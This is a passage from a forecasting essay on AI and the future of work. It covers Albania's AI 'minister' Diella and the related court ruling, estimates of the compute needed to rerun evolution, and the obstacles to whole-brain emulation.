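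Laws like these are fairly good at preventing a machine from openly replacing the person who decides, but less good at making that person think about the decision. Article 14 comes closest, though an official who has a stop button and understands automation bias may still not have time to read the file. Legislatures can also repeal or weaken these rules, and Shulman expects pressure on them to do so if the rules become expensive.

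### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania appears to have gone further than any other country in giving AI a political title. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister responsible for public procurement, the government's purchases from private companies. Diella had started as a chatbot that helped people use the government's website. Rama promised that it would make procurement "100 percent free of corruption", according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. Opposition politicians objected that the constitution doesn't allow a machine to be a minister. Diella's avatar replied in a speech that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood" (Semini, 2025, *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament*).

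Legally, Diella isn't a minister. The presidential decrees that appointed Rama and his cabinet made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". When 39 opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees, the Constitutional Court rejected their case in October 2026 and published its reasons in November. The Albanian press report *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (24 Orë, 2026) says the court found that Diella is a software platform with no legal personality and that the decrees don't make it a member of the cabinet. The court held that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body that legally holds it. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that the court wants public institutions to ensure human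 oversight and be able to suspend a system if someone might have tampered with it.

The court decided that it had no jurisdiction on the grounds the opposition had chosen, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* explains, so it didn't declare the arrangement constitutional. Two judges disagreed and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). But the court's view of who holds public power is clear, and it would be hard to reconcile with an AI that actually awarded contracts by itself.

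Rama first said, in September 2025, that decisions on public tenders would move out of the ministries and, step by step, to Diella. McCarthy Tétrault later described a version that leaves the final decisions to people. Diella would help write the specifications for each purchase, set price limits and eligibility rules, and check that companies had submitted valid documents. A human procurement expert would review its recommendations at every stage before they became official.

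Even this more limited role doesn't seem to have started properly. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción* (2026) cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation that found Diella's role in tenders was still unclear after almost a year. The head of the procurement agency said the project was "still in development" and that her colleagues had only just finished the technical specifications. The Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* (2026) reports that the economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by autumn of next year.

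Rama's more recent descriptions are also more modest. According to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*, AI will analyse risks and prepare documents under a new centralised system, and Diella will keep a file on each company so that bidders don't have to resubmit the same papers. A second AI system, Gjoni, will also work on procurement. In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama says that losing bidders will be able to check the whole process manually. So there is no good evidence that Diella has decided any tender, and officials remain legally responsible for all of them.

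Prosecutors are investigating the agency that built and runs Diella, alleging that its managers rigged tenders worth tens of millions of euros. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to do it. Kayser-Bril had warned in 2025 that opaque software could make this kind of corruption easier, because an insider could change the code or training data to favour one company and leave no trace. If so, automating a decision could in practice give it to whoever maintains the software, and the public might find it harder to tell who that is.

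Romania tried something less ambitious. In March 2023 its government introduced Ion, an "AI councillor" meant only to advise it by summarising what citizens wanted. According to Kayser-Bril, the prime minister demonstrated Ion in a live conversation that turned out to be staged, and its website had stopped responding by early 2025.

Both projects were partly publicity, which limits what we can learn from them about gradual disempowerment. Artan Fuga, an Albanian professor of communications quoted by DW, calls Diella a political distraction that had the opposition "debating an avatar" when it should have been debating the government. If officials are starting to approve AI recommendations without reading them, they are probably doing so unannounced, in benefits offices and tax departments.

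### Which forecasts include political decisions?

None of the dated forecasts discussed so far predicts when people will lose political authority. AI Impacts asked only whether machines could do the work of legislators and judges, and the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) covers a minister's reading and drafting but not her right to decide.

Full automation includes political decisions only in its strictest sense, an economy that actually runs without human work. Ministers and judges do paid work too, so this definition, taken literally, excludes a country with even one salaried human judge. This is another reason to expect such an economy, if it ever comes, much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

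Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control of political decisions but don't estimate when. They suggest measuring the process, for example by tracking what share of major corporate decisions AI mostly makes. A government could similarly publish how often its officials overrule AI recommendations, and forecasters could predict that number. A fall in it would be hard to interpret, though, because officials might have stopped checking or the AI might have stopped making mistakes. To tell which, someone would have to plant errors in the AI's recommendations and count how many the officials caught.

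## How much computing would it take to rerun evolution?

The usual estimate is that rerunning evolution would take about 10^41 FLOP, some 200 trillion times as much as the largest publicly known AI training run. Forecasters who use simulation to set a latest likely date for full automation need to know when people could afford that much computing.

Reasonable changes to the assumptions move the 10^41 estimate by ten orders of magnitude or more. Even if the estimate is right, the wait for that much computing could be 20 years or almost a century, depending on which computing trend continues, and there are good economic and physical reasons to doubt the shorter figure.

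### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom count only the computing needed to simulate nervous systems, because a programmer could skip much of what evolution did. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody would have to recreate the chemistry that powers living cells.

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. This estimate is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom then multiply by ten to include every other animal, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, which gives 10^25. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10^18 neurons altogether.

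The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which reproduces a neuron's electrical behaviour realistically, takes 1.2 million. Dividing each neuron into many compartments adds another three or four orders of magnitude. Modelling whole groups of neurons together could take two or three orders of magnitude less computing power than the simple model.

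Shulman and Bostrom imagine running a billion years of evolution in one year, so the computer must simulate a billion seconds every second. The table multiplies each figure for computing per neuron by 10^25 neurons and by 10^9 for this speedup. The last column multiplies the result by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

| How the neurons are modelled | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed (FLOP/s) | Total work (FLOP) |
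|---|---|---|---|
| In groups | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Singly, very simple | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Singly, Hodgkin–Huxley | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Singly, many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

The speeds range from 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP/s, but Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44. Their top figure matches their inputs, but the bottom one is a thousand times too low. Perhaps they divided by 1,000 to account for grouping neurons but forgot to include the simple model's 1,000 FLOP/s first.

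The error doesn't weaken the conclusion that rerunning evolution is far out of reach, because it makes the job look easier than it is. If the speed of the fastest computer grew tenfold every 6.7 years from its 2012 level, it would reach 10^31 FLOP/s after about 100 years and 10^34 after about 120.

### Where 10^41 comes from

The researcher Ajeya Cotra made the better-known estimate in a report that forecasts when the computing needed to train a transformative AI will become affordable. It is the largest of her six estimates of the computing required, and she gives it a weight of only 10%. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the calculation:

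10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP/s per animal = 10^41 FLOP

The 10^16 seconds is the time since neurons first appeared, rounded down slightly. The typical animal over that time was probably something like a nematode, a tiny worm, and Cotra assumes that its nervous system performs about 10,000 FLOP/s.

Cotra's total is quite close to the bottom of the corrected Shulman and Bostrom range, 3 × 10^41, but the two calculations use different assumptions. Her animals have about 3 × 10^23 neurons in total, based on the 302 neurons of the best-studied nematode. That is a thirtieth as many as Shulman and Bostrom's, but she allows about 33 FLOP/s for each neuron, which is more than their least demanding models use. If a faithful rerun needed Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, her total would rise to roughly 4 × 10^45.

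By this estimate, all the world's animals together did 10^25 FLOP every second. Ahuja and Schmidt point out that training GPT-4 took about as much. They estimate it at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, or about two seconds of the animals' computation. This could mean that engineers search for intelligence far more efficiently than evolution did, or that counting operations is a poor way to measure progress towards it. Ahuja and Schmidt suspect that FLOP is an unsuitable unit, because evolution doesn't consist of arithmetic and nobody knows how to convert it properly.

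### The cost of a world to live in

Animals evolved by interacting with their surroundings and each other, but Cotra's figure includes only what happened inside their nervous systems. Jennifer Lin, one of the critics whose objections Ahuja and Schmidt review, says a rerun would also need a complex environment and simulated bodies to connect the brains to it. It would also need a way to represent all the brain designs evolution could produce, which she doesn't think anyone knows how to specify.

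Simulating the environment might add almost nothing to the computing required. Nuño Sempere, another critic, suggests two existing simulations for comparison. A computer that runs the game Minecraft does about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, and one used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere does about 4 × 10^13. Running them for the whole of evolutionary time would take 5 × 10^27 and 4 × 10^29 FLOP, both negligible compared with 10^41.

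But one Minecraft computer can't simulate a world for 10^21 animals. Suppose the programmer uses as much computing for the world as for the animals, which would only double the total. The world would then get 10^25 FLOP/s, or one Minecraft computer for every 25 square metres of the Earth's surface. That seems more than enough for wolves or people, and probably enough for worms if they don't need much detail. If every worm needed its own Minecraft computer, the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP.

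A blogger called Meandering Moose goes much further and proposes simulating evolution molecule by molecule, since natural selection acts on DNA. The blogger starts with 10^10 people made of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover all other life and the environment, and allows one operation per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, that gives 10^60 FLOP. This is too low for a molecular simulation, which usually advances by about a millionth of a billionth of a second at a time and so needs around 10^15 steps for each simulated second. Each step also takes more than one operation per atom, because every atom affects the atoms around it.

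Shulman and Bostrom doubt that a close copy of nature is the best place to evolve intelligence. A programmer could design an environment that rewards abstract reasoning rather than fast reflexes or sharp eyesight. This is convincing, but it gives up part of the evolutionary estimate's appeal, because we know that the real Earth produced intelligence and don't know whether a simpler substitute would. Using robots in the real world would avoid this problem, but they would have to live at normal speed, and Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating important steps in evolution might then take millions of years.

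### Estimates from sunlight

Ege Erdil avoids counting animals by asking how much computing the Earth's energy could have paid for. He relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics which says that erasing one bit of information uses at least this much energy:

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvin. At 3 K, roughly the temperature of outer space, the minimum is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. Erdil puts the Earth's energy budget at 4 × 10^24 joules a year, enough to erase about 10^47 bits. He then makes four deductions:

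- Each FLOP probably requires erasing 100 to 1,000 bits (2 to 3 orders of magnitude).
- Real physical systems don't get near the Landauer limit (4 to 5).
- Most of the energy had nothing to do with evolution (2 to 3).
- The Earth's surface is at about 300 K, not 3 K (2).

Together these adjustments lower the estimate by 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, to between 10^34 and 10^37 FLOP a year. Erdil settles on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years.

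Ahuja and Schmidt base their estimate on the human brain instead of the theoretical limit. They divide the computing a brain does by the energy in a person's food, and assume that evolution got no more computing than this, on average, from each joule reaching the Earth. This gives them an upper bound of about 2 × 10^40 FLOP, a little below Cotra's figure, and a best guess a thousand times lower.

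Their answer depends heavily on how much computing a brain does, and they cite estimates from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. A person uses about 100 watts, so a person whose brain does 10^12 FLOP/s gets 10^10 FLOP per joule. In *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, the roboticist Alan Winfield estimates that at most 5.7 × 10^30 joules of sunlight were available to living things over the whole of evolution. Multiplying the two gives 6 × 10^40 FLOP, fairly near Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound. But with 10^16 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range that Restrepo uses for the brain, the same calculation gives 6 × 10^44, which is close to Erdil's estimate. Uncertainty about how much computing a brain does is therefore enough to explain the whole difference between 10^40 and 10^45.

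These estimates also describe what evolution itself did, and simulating a process can take more energy than the process. Winfield estimates that simulating a nematode's nervous system takes about 9 joules an hour, some 2,000 times what the whole living worm uses. So the Earth's energy budget doesn't limit how much energy a simulation might need.

### How much could a better search save?

Evolution was not directed at producing intelligence, and it was a very wasteful way to produce it. Shulman and Bostrom list several ways in which a programmer could do better. Natural selection often works against bigger brains because they use more energy and take longer to mature, and learning is of little use to an animal that will probably soon be killed by a predator. Much of evolution is unrelated to intelligence, including the continuing contest between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that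 have always been fatal keep occurring, and a species can get stuck with a design that no small change improves. A programmer could set a smooth series of increasingly hard intelligence tests and breed from the creatures that did best.

Shorter tests alone might save a lot of computing. A human takes about 20 years, or 175,000 hours, to grow up. If an hour-long test of a ready-made adult brain were as informative as a childhood, it would cut the computing for each humanlike creature by five orders of magnitude. The saving would be much smaller for worms, which live for weeks, and a creature that has to learn may need its childhood anyway.

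Shulman and Bostrom write that the total saving "could be 5 or 10 or 25 orders of magnitude". That would reduce 10^41 FLOP to somewhere between 10^36 and 10^16. The higher figure is still about two billion times the largest known training run, while a computer that can run Minecraft could do the lower one in under six hours. The lower figure is hard to believe, because people have run evolutionary programs for decades with far more computing and haven't produced human-level intelligence. But a saving of 25 orders would be easier to believe if copying evolution actually took 10^51 FLOP, since that would leave 10^26.

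Some researchers estimate that a feasible rerun might require cutting the computing needed by up to thirty orders of magnitude, and they doubt that programmers could find a large enough reduction. The case for some reduction is very strong, but nobody has a good way to calculate its size, and it matters more than any of the other corrections.

### Evolution may have been lucky

All of this assumes that a second run would also produce intelligence. But everyone who wonders how easily intelligence evolves lives on a planet where it did, and that would be true whether it evolved on nearly every planet with life or on only one in 10^1000. If it is very rare, a single rerun of the Earth's history would almost certainly produce no intelligent creatures, and a programmer would have to simulate a huge number of planets to get any.

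Philosophers disagree about what we can learn from our own existence in a case like this. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the disagreement with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You find that you are in one of the first ten rooms, and you have to judge how the coin landed.

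Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails, so finding yourself in one of those rooms makes heads a hundred times as likely as tails. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) also treats your existence as evidence that many people exist. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you see your room number, and seeing it brings you back to even odds.

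The self-indication assumption (SIA) implies that intelligence almost certainly evolves fairly easily, because there would be far more observers like us if it did. But SIA leads to such conclusions almost regardless of the evidence. Someone who accepts it and sees any chance that the universe contains infinitely many people like us has to become certain that it does. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), our existence is no evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, so we have to look at the details of the Earth's history.

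Clever animals have evolved more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a small wormlike creature with an extremely simple nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved large nervous systems, good memories and the ability to use tools. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Our existence required our own ancestors to become clever, but it didn't require crows or octopuses to do so, so evolving from a worm's intelligence to a crow's is probably not extraordinarily hard. This evidence doesn't cover the origin of nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom say happened only once, or the step from a crow's intelligence to a human's.

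The timing of human evolution also suggests how many improbable steps it took. Suppose evolution had to complete several "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the Earth stays habitable. The chance of completing n of them within a time t is proportional to t^n. Humans appeared about 4.4 billion years into a habitable period of perhaps 5.5 billion, or 80% of the way through. Among the rare planets where evolution completes all n steps, the share where it does so this early is therefore 0.8^n. With seven hard steps that is 21%, as Robin Hanson calculated, and with a hundred it is about one in five billion. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and probably no more than one in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

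This limits how many hard steps there were but not how hard they were. A step that normally takes 100 billion years leaves the same record as one that takes a trillion, because on any planet where observers evolved, either step must have happened quickly.

Even so, bad odds may add less computation than one would expect. Ahuja and Schmidt describe an estimate by Erdil that draws on a model of Hanson's, in which about one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. Simulating 10^20 planets would raise the computation required from 10^41 to 10^61. But a programmer could also simulate one planet for longer. With six hard steps, running it ten times as long multiplies the chance of success by a million, so running it about 2,000 times as long would help as much as simulating 10^20 planets. With only three hard steps, it would have to run about five million times as long.

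Erdil concludes that luck adds at most six orders of magnitude, for a total of 10^47, and might add none. He argues that all the abilities that matter for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, which is probably too short a time to include a hard step. A programmer who started with working nervous systems could also skip any hard steps that came before them, such as the origin of life.

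### Twenty years or a century

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, according to the research institute Epoch AI. A run of 10^41 FLOP would be 14.3 orders of magnitude larger.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the computing used to train the most advanced language models has grown fivefold, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, a year since 2020. At that rate, the required growth of 14.3 orders of magnitude would take about 20 years (14.3 ÷ 0.7). The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate it would take 36 years. At the rate Shulman and Bostrom give for ordinary computers, tenfold every 6.7 years, it would take 96 years.

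The table applies the same three rates to other estimates of the job.

| Estimate of the total work | FLOP | Years at 5× a year | Years at 2.5× a year | Years at 10× per 6.7 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, less ten orders for better search | 10^31 | 6 | 11 | 29 |
| Cotra, less five orders | 10^36 | 13 | 23 | 62 |
| Cotra | 10^41 | 20 | 36 | 96 |
| Erdil, from the Earth's energy | 10^45 | 26 | 46 | 123 |
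| Cotra, plus six orders for luck | 10^47 | 29 | 51 | 136 |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neurons | 4 × 10^51 | 36 | 63 | 167 |
| Meandering Moose, every atom | 10^60 | 48 | 84 | 223 |

The starting point may be out of date, because companies could have done bigger runs without saying so. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has as much computing power as 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 does roughly 10^15 FLOP/s at the precision used for training, so the centre could do about 3.5 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months at full speed. Starting from that figure would shorten the wait for 10^41 FLOP by less than three years at the fastest rate and by about 12 years at the slowest.

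The choice of growth rate matters much more. At fivefold growth a year, even simulating every atom looks possible within half a century, which is a good reason to doubt that the rate should be extended that far.

### Why the fast growth can't last

Companies have achieved fivefold annual growth partly by training for longer. Epoch AI finds that training runs have been getting 1.4 times longer each year, but that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, companies will reach that length around 2027. If runs stop getting longer, annual growth falls from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and the wait rises from 20 years to 26.

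The leading companies have also been taking a growing share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI points out that once they have most of those chips, their computing can grow only about as fast as total chip production. That would bring growth down towards 2.5 times a year.

Even increasing computing by 2.5 times a year would soon become unaffordable. Performance per dollar is improving by 49% a year, so spending would have to grow by about 68% a year to make up the rest. Investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the world's yearly output is a little over $100 trillion, so spending would overtake output in about nine years. If the economy grew by 20% a year, as it might if machines did all the work, this would take about 14 years, still well short of the 36 needed to reach 10^41 operations. With a fixed budget and chips that kept improving by 49% a year, reaching 10^41 would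 take 83 years.

Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s, uses 1.1 gigawatts and cost $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. At full speed it does about 7 × 10^20 FLOP/s, so 10^41 FLOP would take it 4.5 trillion years, over 300 times the age of the universe. Finishing in one year would take 4.5 trillion such centres.

It uses about 1.6 × 10^-12 joules per operation, so the rerun would need 1.6 × 10^29 joules. Winfield gives the world's energy use in 2010 as 539 × 10^18 joules. The rerun would need about 290 million times that amount, or all the energy the Earth gets from the Sun in 39,000 years.

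Chips will become more efficient, but ordinary computers can't use less energy than the Landauer limit, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased at room temperature. If an operation erases 100 to 1,000 bits, as Erdil assumes, it needs at least 3 × 10^-19 to 3 × 10^-18 joules. Chips could therefore become 500,000 to 5 million times more efficient, which provides about six of the more than fourteen orders of magnitude required. The rest would have to come from using more energy. Even with chips at the Landauer limit, 10^41 FLOP would take 50 to 500 times the energy the world used in 2010.

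There are possible ways around this. Reversible computing isn't subject to the limit because it avoids erasing information, but nobody has built a large computer that works that way. Colder computers have a lower limit, but on Earth the refrigeration would use up the energy saved. A civilisation that collected sunlight in space could have far more energy. All of these are conceivable over a century or two, but the growth of AI training since 2020 is no evidence that such new technologies will arrive on time.

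If a more efficient search saved ten orders of magnitude, rerunning evolution would take 10^31 FLOP, which about 450 data centres like New Carlisle could do in a year. They would cost some $16 trillion today and use about 3% as much energy as the world did in 2010. If chips kept improving by 49% a year, the price would fall to $1 trillion in seven years. Whether anyone can ever afford to rerun evolution therefore depends more on how much of it the simulation can leave out than on how fast chips improve.

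## How far off is the simulation of a human brain?

Simulating a human brain is probably at least several decades away, and neuroscientists' median forecast is about a century. The main obstacle is that nobody has the measurements such a simulation would have to start from, whereas the main obstacle to rerunning evolution is computing power. With a fairly realistic model of each neuron, simulating one human brain for twenty years would take about 6.5 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly an eighth of the largest known AI training run.

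### Scan, interpret, run

Sandberg and Bostrom divide whole brain emulation, the copying of a particular brain in software, into three stages. The first is scanning. Technicians would preserve the brain chemically, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. This process would destroy the brain. The images would need a resolution of about 5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) within each slice and 50 between slices, because the thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide.

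Next, software lines up the images of the slices, follows each neuron from one slice to the next, and finds the synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. This produces a wiring diagram, or "connectome". The software must also work out what type of cell each neuron is and how strongly it affects its neighbours.

Finally, a computer runs the model, calculating what every neuron does from one moment to the next. The emulation would also need a simulated body and surroundings, but by Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, these would take less than 1% as much computing as the brain itself.

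Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between an emulation that behaves like a typical human and one that keeps a particular person's memories and skills. The first useful emulations would probably be of the second kind, copied from people who already knew the job, because a typical human brain with no memories would have to learn to talk before it could learn bookkeeping. The copy wouldn't have to be perfect for the emulation to work in a grocery.

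### How much detail would it need?

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from abstract models of what each brain region does down to quantum physics. The table shows the eight levels for which they estimated the computing speed needed to simulate a human brain in real time. Each level includes the details in the rows above it. The last column gives their 2008 estimates of when a fast enough computer would cost $1 million. The earlier year assumes that computers improve at the pace of supercomputers, and the later one at the pace of ordinary computers.

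| What the model tracks | Speed (FLOP/s) | Memory (terabytes) | Affordable for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 50 | 2008–2023 |
| Firing of single neurons | 10^18 | 8,000 | 2019–2042 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 10,000 | 2033–2068 |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 10^25 | 10^6 | 2044–2087 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10^26 | 10^7 | 2048–2093 |
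| States of protein complexes | 10^27 | 10^8 | 2052–2100 |
| Positions of protein complexes | 10^30 | 10^9 | 2063–2119 |
| Single molecules | 10^43 | 3 × 10^14 | 2111–2201 |

The supercomputer trend has turned out too optimistic. At the price of Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle data centre, $1 million buys about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, which is a fiftieth of what a brain simulation needs to track the firing of single neurons.

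A model can leave out small details only if a simple rule can summarise their effects on everything larger. Sandberg and Bostrom call this "scale separation". Computers have it, because a program does the same thing whatever the individual electrons in the chip are doing. Turbulent water lacks it because small eddies change the large ones, so predicting the large ones requires computing the small ones too. If the brain had no scale separation at any level, emulating it would be infeasible.

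At the 2007 workshop that led to the roadmap, most participants thought an emulation would have to track something between the firing of single neurons and the concentrations of small molecules. Two were more optimistic, and two thought the first emulations might need to track protein complexes. Even the consensus range spans a ten-million-fold difference in the computing power required. Researchers haven't narrowed it much since. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still calls the necessary level of detail a central, unresolved question.

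### Why fast computers aren't enough

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons. With the realistic Hodgkin–Huxley model for each neuron, running a whole brain in real time would take:

86 × 10^9 neurons × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP/s per neuron ≈ 10^17 FLOP/s

The New Carlisle data centre is almost 7,000 times as fast as this. Dividing each neuron into many compartments would raise the requirement to between 10^20 and 10^21 FLOP/s, which is still about what the data centre can do. It reaches that speed only with the low-precision arithmetic used for AI training, which may not be precise enough to simulate neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues note that two to five compartments per neuron may often be enough, which would keep the total below 10^18 FLOP/s.

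Actual simulations run far more slowly than these sums suggest. Yamazaki and colleagues used Japan's K computer to simulate a human-sized cerebellum, the part of the brain that coordinates movement, with 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses. If each synapse takes ten operations every millisecond, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume, simulating it in real time would take about 5.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s. That is about five times the K computer's speed, so each second of brain activity should have taken about five seconds to simulate, but it took 578 seconds.

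Zanichelli and colleagues say the main hardware limits are now memory and the connections between chips. To update a synapse, a chip has to fetch the synapse's strength from memory, do a few operations and perhaps store the result, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. When a neuron fires, the computer also has to send a signal to thousands of other neurons, many of them on other chips. AI training suits modern chips much better because it does many operations on each number fetched from memory.

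Suppose a brain has 10^15 synapses and the computer stores eight bytes for each, as Sandberg and Bostrom assume. Reading all of them every millisecond would move 8 × 10^18 bytes a second. A more efficient program could read only the synapses of neurons that had just fired. Human neurons typically fire up to about four times a second, so this would cut the traffic by a factor of 250 or more, but the remaining traffic would still be enormous.

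Memory also largely determines what an emulation would cost. About a hundred Nvidia H100 chips could in theory supply 10^17 FLOP/s. But storing eight bytes for each synapse would take 8,000 terabytes, the memory of about 28,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips. Zanichelli and colleagues allow less memory per neuron for a mouse, and by their figures a human brain would need between 4,500 and 9,000 chips. At $50,000 a chip, roughly what New Carlisle cost for each H100's worth of computing, the hardware for one emulated person would cost between about $200 million and $1.4 billion.

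An emulation could therefore do everything a grocer does and still not count as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which requires machines to be cheaper than workers. Hardware prices might have to fall a thousandfold before it met that requirement.

### Scanning so far

Researchers finished the first wiring diagram, of a worm with 300 neurons, in 1986, after about 15 years of work. They now have complete diagrams of fruit fly brains, which contain about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software did most of the tracing for one of these diagrams, but people spent a combined 33 working years correcting its mistakes.

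The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have mapped in this detail is a cubic millimetre of the visual cortex, about 0.2% of the brain. It contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Software traced them, but by January 2025 people had checked only about 1,700 of the long fibres that carry neurons' output. The largest mapped piece of human brain is also about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain. It contains about 16,000 cells, and the researchers had checked only 104 of them when they released the data.

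Experts took more than three and a half hours to check each human neuron. At that rate, checking a whole brain would take 150 million people a year of work. Imaging the brain within ten years would require about 30,000 current electron microscopes working in parallel, and the images would fill at least two billion terabytes.

However, costs have been falling quickly. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the worm diagram cost $16,500 per neuron in today's money, compared with about $100 for recent work on young zebrafish. The newest tracing software has also cut some important kinds of error by at least a factor of ten. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. But Zanichelli and colleagues expect a comprehensive mouse programme to cost between $100 million and $1 billion, and at that cost per neuron a human brain would cost between $120 billion and $1.2 trillion.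 That is expensive but not absurd when annual investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion. Scanning also has no deadline, because preserved tissue keeps. So people could probably map a human brain eventually if they wanted to badly enough.

### What a wiring diagram leaves out

A wiring diagram may not be enough to build a working emulation. Researchers have had one for the worm C. elegans for forty years, but nobody has built an emulation that reproduces everything the worm does.

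An electron microscope shows where the synapses are but reveals little about their chemistry. Simulating a brain requires knowing whether each synapse excites or inhibits the next neuron, how strongly, and how this changes with use. Neurons also release chemicals that affect cells they aren't wired to. In one experiment on worms, researchers activated neurons with light and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often didn't travel as the wiring diagram predicted, apparently because of these chemicals. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, which are one kind of signalling chemical, and Zanichelli and colleagues say no worm simulation includes them.

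Recording a living brain would supply some of the missing information, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons at once with enough resolution to tell them apart. In mice, researchers can record about a million neurons, or roughly 1% of the brain, but only twice a second, which is too slow to catch individual firings. In humans, they can record about a hundred at a time from a single probe during surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain.

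Their alternative is to study small animals until researchers find rules that predict what a neuron does from its shape and chemistry, and then apply those rules to a scanned human brain. Some evidence suggests this could work. In the mouse cortex, the size of a synapse is a good guide to its strength. But this plan depends on discoveries as well as bigger machines. It is much easier to estimate when 30,000 microscopes will be affordable than when somebody will find the right rules, or whether rules from flies and mice will hold for people.

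### What simulations have reproduced

The table shows some of the most advanced brain simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues had found by September 2025.

| Brain | What the simulation included | What it reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Worm | 136 of 300 neurons, with a body | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Fruit fly | More than 127,000 neurons, without a body | 91% of 164 experimental results, mainly on feeding and grooming |
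| Mouse | 231,000 neurons in the visual cortex, most of them highly simplified | Typical firing rates and responses to moving patterns |
| Rat | 4.2 million neurons and 14.2 billion synapses in the cortex | Spontaneous activity and responses to whisker movements |
| Human cerebellum | 68 billion neurons and 5.4 trillion synapses | Firing rates during a reflex eye movement |
| Whole human brain | 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses | Brain-scan signals and people's ratings of emotional pictures |

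The fly simulation is the most impressive, because it used the real wiring diagram and its creators adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses. It correctly predicted what happened when experimenters switched particular neurons on or off in real flies. But the simulated neurons don't fire until something stimulates them, and the tests concentrated on two of the more than a hundred behaviours that real flies have. Philip Shiu, who led this work, is a co-author of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues.

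The whole-brain human simulation is much less like a real brain, though it sounds more advanced. Its creators had no wiring diagram, so they estimated the connections from scans that divide the brain into 3-millimetre cubes, each containing about two million neurons on average. They then tuned the simulation to match brain-scan signals, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. Many different sets of connections might fit those signals equally well, so a good match doesn't show that the simulation works as the brain does. It also ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time on about 14,000 chips, so an eight-hour shift in the grocery would take three to six weeks.

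Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that a modest cluster of computers could already simulate a fly's brain, modeling each neuron as several compartments. Eighteen years later, the best whole-brain fly simulation is still far simpler, even though computers are much faster. This is good evidence that computing power hasn't been the main obstacle to emulation.

### Would emulations arrive before other human-level AI?

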